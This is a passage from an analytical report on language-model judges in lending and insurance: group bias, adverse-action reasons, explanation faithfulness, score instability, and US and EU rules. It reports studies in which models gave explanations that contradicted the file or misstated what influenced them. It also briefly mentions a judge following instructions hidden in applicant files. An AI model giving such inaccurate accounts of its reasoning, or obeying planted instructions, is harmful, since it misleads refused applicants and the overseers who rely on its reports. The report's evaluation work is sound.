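Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of address directly by comparing two versions of each refused mortgage application. The versions differed only in the neighborhood's share of minority residents and its income relative to the surrounding area, and they matched the incomes closely. With no added instruction about bias, Llama 3.1 refused the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and minority group tested. In New York, it refused 54.7% of applications when applicants appeared to live in Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to live in mostly white ones. The disparate-impact ratio, which compares approval rates, is 0.69.

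A version of Llama with extra training on finance showed significant gaps in 13 combinations, Qwen2.5 showed them in 11, and Mistral showed almost none. Swapping names on these applications could not have revealed these gaps, because both copies of an application would have had the same neighborhood.

The experiment probably exaggerates what a careful lender would see. Its prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender has no good reason to do. It also left out the applicant's credit score and savings, because the public records do not contain them, and the models may have relied on the neighborhood instead. An ordinary address would give a model a weaker signal of the area's minority share, but a model larger than these four may know more about the area.

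#### Writing style

An applicant's wording can also reveal which group they belong to. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites research in which language models gave worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Another study it cites found that this bias grew when models compared texts in different dialects side by side. Swapping names on a form filled in with standard English would detect neither effect.

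Priest's experiment on consumer complaints helps explain why models treat writing styles differently. GPT-4o-mini slightly favored a college-educated style, and this preference was associated several times as strongly with vocabulary, grammar and politeness as with any feature of the complaint's content. The gap between styles was also larger when another model could identify the intended education level (0.053 of a level on a three-level remedy scale) than when the style was ambiguous (0.009).

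GPT-4o-mini's decisions varied with the style of a text, even though it labeled 96% of the texts as written by young people and 92% as written by college graduates, whatever the style. Asking the model to guess who wrote a text would therefore not have revealed the variation. A lender has to compare the decisions themselves, as Priest did.

### Compared with an ordinary scorecard

A lender that gives up its language-model judge would probably return to a scorecard, and scorecards produce gaps too. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, fitted conventional models to 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models used a protected trait as an input. The results for the most disadvantaged group, which Alcarva defines by ethnicity and social position together, were as follows:

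| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The logistic regression's acceptance rate was also 16.5 percentage points lower for that group's good payers than for other good payers. It would still pass any name-swap test, because it has no field for names and changing the name can't change the score. A judge that passes such a test has met a standard that an ordinary scorecard meets automatically.

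Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second one that predicts each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first when the second is correct. Reweighing, a simpler method, balances the groups by giving some past loans more weight in training. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Alcarva concludes that fairness reduces accuracy less than lenders assume, though these figures come from one lender.

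A lender that rents a language model usually can't use either method, because both change how the model is trained. It can adjust the scores or decisions afterwards, for example by accepting more applicants from the disadvantaged group whose scores are close to the cut-off. But two applicants with the same score would then get different decisions because of their group, which may itself be unlawful.

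A gap in acceptance rates does not prove that a model treats similar applicants unequally. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examined automated systems used by American mortgage lenders that do not use race as an input. These systems approved minority applicants less often than white applicants, who tended to have higher credit scores and to borrow less relative to what they owned. Recorded differences in risk explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. This suggests that unequal treatment of similar applicants now plays a limited part in mortgage refusals. The differences in risk may still be unfair, because past discrimination may have contributed to them.

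Chhun and colleagues describe a way to separate the model's contribution from differences between groups that already existed. The lender compares the gap in the model's predictions with the gap in what borrowers later did. Suppose 90% of group A's past borrowers repaid and 84% of group B's did. A judge that predicts average repayment rates of 90% and 84% from their original applications has reproduced the existing gap, while one that predicts 90% and 80% has widened it from six points to ten.

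Even this comparison can miss a gap if the groups are too broad. A judge can treat men and women alike on average while marking down women under 25. In workshops with French banks and insurers, the supervisor found that firms almost always examined one trait at a time. Combining traits produces smaller groups, in which a real gap may be indistinguishable from chance. Chhun and colleagues therefore recommend that a firm that finds no gap also state the smallest gap it could have detected.

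## Reasons given to refused applicants

A refused applicant can't learn from group figures what counted against her own file. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused consumer credit to the lender's reasons. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the lender can't just say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

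Congress wanted refused applicants to learn something useful, such as that they had changed jobs too recently or already owed too much, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require a lender to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if it is unclear how those factors relate to creditworthiness. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

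The commentary requires the reasons given under a scoring system to be factors the system scored, and those given under a judgmental system to be factors the person deciding reviewed. A language-model judge fits neither description well, because it has no list of scored factors and is not a person. Referring applicants with borderline scores to a person doesn't avoid the problem, because if that person refuses them, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the person's review.

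US guidance on complex models is weaker than it was. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders could choose reasons from the Bureau's sample form that did not accurately reflect the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal notice, quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, describes the step as "not necessarily final" but tells the Bureau not to enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models, so Better Markets can still argue that the law already requires specific and accurate reasons.

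In the EU, the duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarizes the leading case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she later received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted that assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because the person must be able to understand the decision well enough to contest it.

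This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard makes accurate reasons easy to find because each factor adds a known number of points. Under the commentary, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either applicants who barely passed or all applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

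Take the invented scorecard with a cut-off of 70, and suppose that Keller's credit score is 679, which gives her 65 points. With invented averages for applicants who just passed, the comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Keller's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Points below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 15 | 27 | 12 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
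| Debt payments | 20 | 16 | −4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 20 | 18 | −2 | 0 |

The lender gives the applicant's credit score as the reason for refusing her, because she earned fewer points for it than people who got loans. If the lender had compared her points with the maximum for each item instead, it would also have listed her time in the job, although she did as well on that as people who got loans. Even with a scorecard, the reasons depend partly on which comparison the lender uses, but anyone with the table of points can check them.

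### Reasons that a model writes

A language-model judge has no points to compare. If the lender asks why Keller scored 72, the judge generates more text, which isn't guaranteed to name the facts that affected the score. Even an explanation written before the score can leave out something that affected it, such as the applicant's grammar.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, Beas and Díaz (2024) tested both predictions and explanations for Chile's financial regulator. They took 10,000 anonymized bank borrowers, a tenth of whom had defaulted, and turned ten facts about each into sentences. With prompting alone, GPT-4o did best, with an AUC of 0.753. Fine-tuning (further training on similar cases) raised GPT-3.5 to 0.802. A logistic regression reached 0.791, and LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.817. LightGBM's lead was larger in average precision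 (0.452 against 0.407), which depends more on picking out the few defaulters. All the trained models learned from only 1,000 borrowers at a time, and a bank could give a conventional model far more.

Beas and Díaz then had the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 explain its predictions for 100 borrowers. A credit risk expert with more than 25 years' experience rated the explanations, believing a junior analyst had written them. He gave them an average of 5.5 out of 7, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.7. That interval reflects differences between explanations and doesn't measure how far another expert would have disagreed.

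Some explanations left out facts that could have changed the analysis. Others contradicted the file. For example, some reported no late payments when the file recorded some, or called debt payments equal to 100% of income manageable. The paper prints one explanation in full, for a borrower whom the model gave a 100% probability of default. The first reason given is a payment more than 90 days late, but the field cited is zero, so there was no such delay. The explanation even adds that a value of one would have indicated more risk. The other two reasons, a history of shorter delays and the lack of a mortgage guarantee, match the file. The explanation doesn't mention a debt-to-income ratio of about 8.5 or the field that records a recent delay of more than 30 days elsewhere in the financial system.

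A lender that copied the first reason into a notice would give the applicant a false reason. The expert could catch such errors because he had the borrower's data. He could not tell whether the reasons that matched the data had influenced the prediction, so a rating of 5.5 is evidence that the explanations were plausible but not that they were accurate in the sense Regulation B requires.

### Stated reasons and measured influence

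To find out whether a model's reasons are accurate, researchers compare them with a measure of what influenced its predictions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the factors behind it. It starts from reference cases and switches the factors to the applicant's values one after another. A factor's share is the average change when it is switched, over all possible orders:

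$$a_j = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_j^{\pi}\cup\{j\}\big) - v\big(P_j^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Here *M* is the number of factors, *P<sub>j</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the set of factors switched before factor *j* in order *π*, and *v* is the average prediction after a given set is switched. In practice, researchers sample a few orders because 21 factors can be ordered in more than 10<sup>19</sup> ways.

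AlMarri and colleagues had four small open models predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the lapse of financial licences. They also asked each model whether a given factor would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answer with the direction that SHAP measured. Agreement averaged between 25% and 57%, depending on the model and on whether it had to give a rationale. Random guessing would get 33%. On the loan data, Gemma 2 matched SHAP on 8 of 12 factors, while Qwen2.5 matched it on 4, or 3 when it had to give a rationale. The models were sometimes wrong even about the three factors that influenced them most.

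*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team, shows how such an error could affect an applicant. In Gemma 2's explanation, a high debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, as a loan officer would expect. But SHAP indicated that high ratios raised the model's estimate of repayment. If a lender using this model told Keller that her debts were too high, she might pay them off and get a lower score.

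AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models answer from the ordinary meaning of a factor's name, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest using neutral labels to reduce this effect. They asked the models about each factor in general, without an applicant's file, so the results do not show how often the rationale for a particular decision is wrong. The models were also small and are now old, and the SHAP values came from only four sampled orders. The results are still enough to reject the assumption that a model's statements about what influences it are accurate. AlMarri and colleagues advise against using such models for credit without safeguards.

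### Same verdict, different reasons

If a stated reason explains a decision, the model should give it again when the lender repeats the request. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested this at Workday, which sells personnel software. Four models checked 320 synthetic performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no criteria and wrote a justification before each answer. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature zero.

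The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala measured the stability of the justifications by grouping those with the same meaning and taking the share of runs in the largest group. For word-count checks, this share was 19% in one set of texts and 30% in the other. A model could count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and correctly conclude both times that the text was under a limit of 200. For subjective criteria, such as whether a statement was action-oriented, the share ranged from 35% to 83%. It was above 90% for criteria that a model could settle by finding particular items in the text, such as two of the employee's listed skills.

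The grouping was strict, so some of the instability in the subjective criteria may come from rewording. The study used personnel texts instead of credit files and did not check whether the verdicts were right. But its results are consistent with Suzuki's tests on medical device documents, in which the supporting evidence changed more often than the verdict.

Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code to verify whatever it can. A lender would then calculate that Keller's debt payments are 12% of her income and give the judge that figure. Reasons that cite a recorded figure would probably be more stable than "weak overall profile". Stable reasons could still be false, since Gemma 2 could have given the same wrong answer about debt every time.

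### Changing one fact at a time

A lender can measure influence without asking the model for reasons. It changes one fact in the refused file, scores the new version many times, and compares the average with that of the original. This suits EU law well, because the Court of Justice suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For fact *j*, the effect and its standard error are

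$$\Delta_j = \bar s_j - \bar s_0, \qquad SE = \sigma_{\text{run}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

where *s̄*<sub>0</sub> is the average score of the original file, *s̄<sub>j</sub>* is the average after the change, *σ*<sub>run</sub> is the spread between runs and *k* is the number of runs for each version.

Suppose that Keller averages 72 against a cut-off of 75, with a spread of 4 points between runs, and that the lender scores each version 20 times. The standard error is 1.3 points. Since the lender is testing five facts, it counts only effects of at least 2.58 standard errors, or 3.3 points, which keeps the chance of reporting any false reason to about 5%. As with the scorecard, it replaces each fact with the average for applicants who just passed. The results might be:

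| Fact changed | From | To | Average score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 72.0 | |
| Credit score | 680 | 710 | 77.1 | +5.1 |
| Savings | $5,000 | $12,000 | 75.9 | +3.9 |
| Annual income | $50,000 | $58,000 | 74.6 | +2.6 |
| Time in current job | 3 years | 5 years | 73.2 | +1.2 |
| Monthly debt payments | $500 | $450 | 72.4 | +0.4 |

The lender would report her credit score and savings. It could not conclude that income didn't matter, because an effect of 2.6 points is too small to separate from noise with 20 runs. With 80 runs the threshold would fall to 1.6 points, and the same effect would count. Too few runs can therefore leave out a principal reason, which the commentary forbids. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ, the lender needs about

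$$k = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2(2.58+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each version. That is 42 runs for an effect of three points and about 370 for an effect of one point.

The lender should measure how much scores vary when the same file is scored repeatedly, particularly for refused applicants. When Beas and Díaz scored 100 borrowers 100 times each at a temperature of 0.5, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5's scores had an average standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points for borrowers it predicted would default and 0.3 for the others.

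#### Cost

With 21 facts and 20 runs of each version, the lender needs 22 × 20 = 440 calls to the model for every refused applicant. AlMarri and colleagues needed about as many per case with SHAP, or about 110,000 calls for 250 cases. At an assumed one cent a call, explaining a refusal would cost $4.40, which is trivial for a mortgage but a lot for a phone contract worth €10 a month. The lender should also run the test soon after the decision, while the model version that produced the score is still available.

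#### When facts interact

Changing one fact at a time can miss reasons that work together. Suppose that raising Keller's savings alone adds one point, raising her credit score alone adds one point, and raising both adds eight. Neither change alone clears the threshold, so the lender would find no reason for the refusal. SHAP would give each fact four points, the average of the one point it adds when changed first and the seven it adds when changed second. Both facts would appear in the notice, but Keller might build up only her savings, apply again and still be refused. Testing every pair would reveal the interaction, but a file with 21 facts would need another 210 versions, or 4,200 calls.

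Some changes also make a file contradict itself. The LendingClub records contain both a grade, such as B, and a sub-grade, such as B3. If the lender changes the grade to A but leaves the sub-grade at B3, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the better grade. The lender has to change such facts together and report them as one reason. The same applies to Keller's income if it appears in a field, on a payslip and in her own letter.

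The test can find only influences the lender thinks to check. If Keller's spelling lowered her score, changing her income and savings would not show it. The lender should also test a version with her text rewritten in standard English. If that raises the score by more than the noise, the lender has found an actual reason for the refusal, and probably one it would not want to defend in a notice.

Most of these difficulties disappear if the model only extracts facts and a scorecard makes the decision, because the reasons are then the items on which the applicant lost points. The model could still misread Keller's savings as $500, and a notice that listed only "savings" would satisfy Regulation B without revealing the mistake. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, Colorado will require banks to show customers the data that AI used to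 refuse them and let them correct errors. An applicant there could therefore see the wrong figure and challenge it.

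## Legal requirements for credit and insurance scores

The main US and EU rules on credit and insurance do not limit how much an applicant's score may change when the lender rewords its prompt or the vendor updates its model. The closest rules cover related matters, such as whether a scoring system has a sound statistical basis. Some bind firms now, and others are guidance that supervisors cannot enforce. The most detailed rules, in the EU's AI Act, will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

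### Model risk guidance for US banks

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded 1997 examination guidance specific to credit scoring models. Regulators expect the new guidance, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

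The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a judge that turns Maria Keller's file into a 78, even if the judge meets that definition, which is debatable. The definition also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. If a language model extracts facts and a scorecard makes the decision, the guidance covers only the scorecard. If fixed rules make the decision, as Richardson and colleagues prefer where the rules are clear, the guidance covers neither step.

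A bank could still apply the guidance's principles to a language-model judge voluntarily. It would validate and monitor the judge, compare its scores with what borrowers later did, and arrange what the guidance calls "effective challenge", a critical review by experts with enough independence to object and enough standing to get changes made. If the judge were a vendor's product, the bank would try to understand its design and development data even if the vendor kept parts of them secret. This is hard with a general-purpose language model, whose vendor may disclose little about the training text.

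The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Under the guidance, banks should use their own governance to determine suitable controls for the tools it does not cover.

The American Banker columnist who objected to the lack of a replacement expects examiners to keep asking how banks test and monitor generative AI. The columnist adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had classed the 2011 text as a rule even though it was labeled guidance. The 2026 text may have as much force in practice, but its explicit disclaimer gives a bank a better answer to an examiner who treats it as a rule.

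Examiners routinely ask banks about AI, using existing tools for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection, according to Quartz (2026). They want banks to have plans for leaving a vendor whose system has been compromised. They also check whether AI tools draw conclusions from information they were not authorized to use. A language-model judge that inferred Keller's age from the year she left college could raise that concern.

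According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Examiners may use this material, but it is not a rule for banks.

In April the federal regulators also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request invites comments and imposes no duties, but often comes before new guidance. There is no mention of its release in the introduction to the OCC's November framework for examiners or in Morrison Foerster's list of the framework's main points, so the regulators may not have issued it yet.

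### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC announced that framework on November 4 in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for everything formerly called artificial intelligence, so it covers ordinary language models. The OCC lists credit decisions first among the covered uses.

The framework's 16 components mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank that tested its judge on 20 files instead of 2,000 would not breach the framework, but an examiner might ask why it chose so few.

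The component on model risk management is the most relevant to the problems of language-model judges. It suggests that a bank adapt its controls to how quickly a system changes, whether it can give different answers to the same input, and how much it relies on third parties or on models that vendors continuously update. These factors cause much of the variation in a judge's scores between versions and repeated runs.

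The rigor, frequency and independence of testing may vary with the materiality of the use. For monitoring, the framework suggests setting thresholds that suit the expected variability, and tracking rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Tracking rare events could catch a judge that follows instructions hidden in a few files, which would barely affect its average accuracy.

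The framework groups vendor risk, documentation and auditability with testing and internal audit under the heading of assurance, which means evidence that controls continue to work. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may record

- what the system is for and what it is not for,
- who may use it and which data it may read, and
- when a person must review its output or suspend it.

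The bank's inventory of systems may link these limits to each system's owner and origin. The framework also treats prompts, outputs and logs as data the bank may need to govern. A bank that followed all this would know which model and prompt had scored Keller, but it would still need the vendor's cooperation to rerun the model.

The possible consequences of failure may matter more than how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

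### Regulation B's test for a scoring system

The framework leaves a bank's existing legal obligations unchanged, and the main one in US lending is Regulation B. It recognizes two ways of evaluating applicants. A credit scoring system can qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions. Every other way of evaluating applicants is a judgmental system. The conditions, and how a prompted language model compares with them, are as follows:

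| Condition | A general-purpose model with a prompt |
|---|---|
| Its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable preceding period | Doubtful, because the model learned from general text and the lender wrote the rubric |
| Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests | Plausible for the whole system, though not for the underlying model |
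| The developer used accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it | The lender can validate it, but writing a prompt is not a statistical method of development |
| The lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it to maintain its predictive ability | Possible, if versions last long enough to test |

A judge that simply reads a file and returns a score would therefore probably fail the conditions, even if it predicted well, because they also concern how the developer built the system.

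Fine-tuning on past borrowers, as Beas and Díaz did, would bring a language model closer to the first condition. A simpler route is to treat the judge's score, *s*, as one input to a conventional equation that the lender fits to its own past applications:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + g\,s$$

Here *p* is the probability of repayment. Suppose the lender obtains *a* = −4 and *g* = 0.08. Keller's score of 78 then gives a 90% probability of repayment. The link between score and repayment now comes from an empirical comparison, so the lender has a much better argument that the complete system qualifies. But the judge's instability still affects the estimate. If another run gives Keller a 72, her estimated probability drops to 85%, and if a new version of the judge scores more harshly, the lender has to fit the equation again.

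Regulation B also allows a lender to use a scoring system obtained from someone else. If the lender can't validate the system on its own credit experience during development, it must do so once it has enough, and a system that fails no longer qualifies for that lender. This requirement is easier to meet with a scorecard, which stays the same while loans mature, than with a hosted language model, which the vendor may retire before the lender can validate it.

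Failing the test is not unlawful, but one main consequence is a tighter limit on how a scoring system may use age. A qualifying system may use age as a predictive factor as long as it does not give a negative value to applicants aged 62 or older. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess a pertinent element of creditworthiness, such as how soon the applicant's income may fall on retirement, although it may always favor older applicants. A lender whose judge does not qualify should therefore leave the date of birth out of the prompt and check whether signs of age elsewhere in the file affect the score.

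Regulation B also requires lenders to keep applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision. Keller's loan would run for 36 months, so a lender that deleted its records as soon as permitted could not compare her original file with the loan's final outcome.

### Disparate impact

US law prohibits lenders from disparate treatment, which means treating applicants less favorably because of a protected trait. For example, a lender may not deduct two points from the scores of one racial group, whether directly or through a deliberately chosen proxy. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The distinction matters for language-model judges because many of their errors come from neutral changes, such as an update that lowers every applicant's score by the same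 amount.

A disparate-impact claim usually proceeds in three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need.

The third step is unusually important for prompts because a lender can try 20 wordings in an afternoon, while developing a second scorecard takes much longer. If one of those wordings predicts repayment equally well and produces a smaller gap, the lender will find it hard to argue that it needed the one it used.

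Federal support for disparate-impact claims has weakened. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give enforcement of them a low priority, and the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the "effects test", which recognizes disparate impact, from Regulation B and to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims. Whether Regulation B supports a claim depends on the text in force on the date of the refusal, so a lender should check that text before relying on either position.

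Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overturn that decision by amending a regulation. State authorities can also act, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest.

Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, with exceptions that include home loans. A lender that wants to compare acceptance rates across racial groups for credit cards or car loans therefore usually has to estimate race from applicants' names and addresses. Errors in those estimates can hide a real gap between groups.

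### Insurance in the United States

States, not the federal government, regulate most insurance. Their regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half of the states had issued it in some form by 2025. The bulletin explains how existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, apply to AI and creates no new statutory duties. Regulators that issue it expect each insurer to have a written program covering governance, testing, vendors and the risk that a model's performance changes over time, and they can ask for records of the program during an examination. An insurer that replaced the model used as its judge without testing the new one would have trouble showing that it had followed such a program.

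The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool to standardize what examiners ask. Its questionnaires cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs that use, which systems carry high risk and what data those systems rely on. The tool doesn't set a pass mark. The NAIC arranged for 12 states to pilot the tool in 2026 before revising it.

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. Life insurers have had to follow a detailed governance regulation since November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Colorado also proposed a numerical test in September 2023, but it was only a draft.

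Under that draft, a life insurer would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity and compare approval rates, after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. It would have to investigate further if a group's approval rate was at least five percentage points lower and the difference was statistically significant.

A judge's severity could determine whether an insurer crosses that threshold. Suppose two groups' scores average 78 and 76, with a standard deviation of 12 and a cut-off of 60. If the factors in the draft explain none of the difference, the approval rates are 93.3% and 90.9%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. If a new version scores everyone ten points lower, the rates fall to 74.8% and 69.1%, and the gap widens to 5.6 percentage points, which triggers further tests. The largest version change that Sunkavalli measured on essays was bigger, equivalent to about 13 points on this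 scale. A more lenient version could also shrink a gap to below the threshold.

In Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, New York's insurance regulator explained how it interprets existing law for the use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. An insurer that ignores the letter risks enforcement under that law. The regulator expects insurers to check for disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups, to have a legitimate and fair explanation for any they find, and to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Insurers should do this before using a system, regularly afterwards, and whenever they make a material change. If a new model version counts as a material change, the letter covers updates that alter group outcomes more directly than the other US insurance rules do. An update that made random errors more common in every group could still pass these checks.

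### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit scores, and when they assess risk and set prices for natural persons in life and health insurance. These categories would cover Keller's loan, but not a loan to a company, motor insurance or home insurance. An insurer that used a judge to assess small businesses, as in Richardson and colleagues' experiment, would therefore not have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

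The duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), they now take effect on December 2, 2027, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, advises banks to test for bias now because retraining a model and revising its data can take months.

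Other rules apply to EU lenders in the meantime. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination have covered automated credit decisions since 2021, and they call for monitoring and for tracing a model's inputs and outputs. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to manage the risks of technology suppliers and to have exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. An exit strategy would help a lender replace a retired model, but the replacement could score applicants differently.

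#### Provider or deployer

The Act divides most duties between a system's provider, who develops it or has it developed, and its deployer, who uses it. According to IT Finanzmagazin, a bank becomes the provider if it develops a scoring system itself or substantially modifies one. The provider is responsible for risk management, data quality, technical documentation and the conformity assessment, while the deployer is mainly responsible for monitoring and human oversight.

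A lender that writes a prompt to turn a general-purpose model into a credit judge will usually be a provider under the EU AI Act, which gives that status to anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. The lender then has a provider's duties for the system, even though it didn't build and doesn't control the model, which is the system's most important part. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to tell firms that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits, but they don't have to keep an old version available until a lender's loans have matured.

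#### Accuracy and robustness

A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which could include different scores for the same file.

The Act gives no figure for any of this, though technical standards may eventually provide more detail. Much therefore depends on which metric the provider reports. The AUC depends only on how a judge ranks applicants, so it will not change if a new version takes five points off every score. The share of correct decisions at the lender's cut-off will usually change, but it would stay the same if a change of layout corrected some decisions and made as many others wrong. To detect such changes, the lender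 would have to report how many applicants got a different decision when nothing relevant in their files had changed.

#### Logs, documentation and oversight

The system must automatically record events that help to trace how it worked, identify risks and monitor its performance. Providers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, and banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. The Act's general rule on logs does not mention prompts, token probabilities or model versions, but a lender would struggle to trace a changed score without recording at least the prompt and the model version. The technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years, describes the system's design, its testing and any changes the provider planned in advance.

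The people who oversee the system must understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. This oversight could help applicants close to the cut-off if the lender shows reviewers how much a score varies. It would do little to correct a judge's severity, because a reviewer who sees one file with a score of 73 can't tell that the judge scores everyone five points too low.

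Since July 2026, an exception in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has made it easier to test for group differences. It allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must replace names with codes, restrict access, delete the data afterwards and document their reasons.

#### Conformity assessment

Before putting a credit or insurance judge into service, the provider must show that the judge meets the Act's requirements. For these uses, the Act prescribes internal control, which means the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and design process, and no outside body has to test the judge. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Financial supervisors can investigate the judge later. Deployers must also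 assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A lender could plan for model updates by specifying which tests a new version must pass before it scores any applicant. An unplanned update that shifted scores by several points might well count as a substantial modification, but the lender would have to rescore old files to detect it.

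The Act's transitional rule exempts systems already in use on December 2, 2027 until their design changes significantly. If replacing the language model counts as such a change, a hosted judge would lose its exemption with the first major update, whereas a scorecard could keep it for years.

### What each duty reaches

The table covers only the duties in this section and leaves out those to give applicants reasons.

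| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Instability it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Guidance, not enforceable | None in the judge itself, only in a scorecard that uses its output | Excludes generative AI |
| OCC examiner framework | Resource for examiners | Repeated runs, vendor updates, rare failures | Banks have no duty to follow it |
| Regulation B scoring test | Binding on lenders that want a qualifying system | Loss of predictive ability, including after an update | A uniform shift that leaves the ranking intact |
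| Disparate impact | Available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act; CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B | Wording, scale or severity that widens a group gap | Errors that affect all groups alike |
| NAIC model bulletin | Supervisory guidance in about half of the states | Changes in performance over time, vendor changes | No numerical limit |
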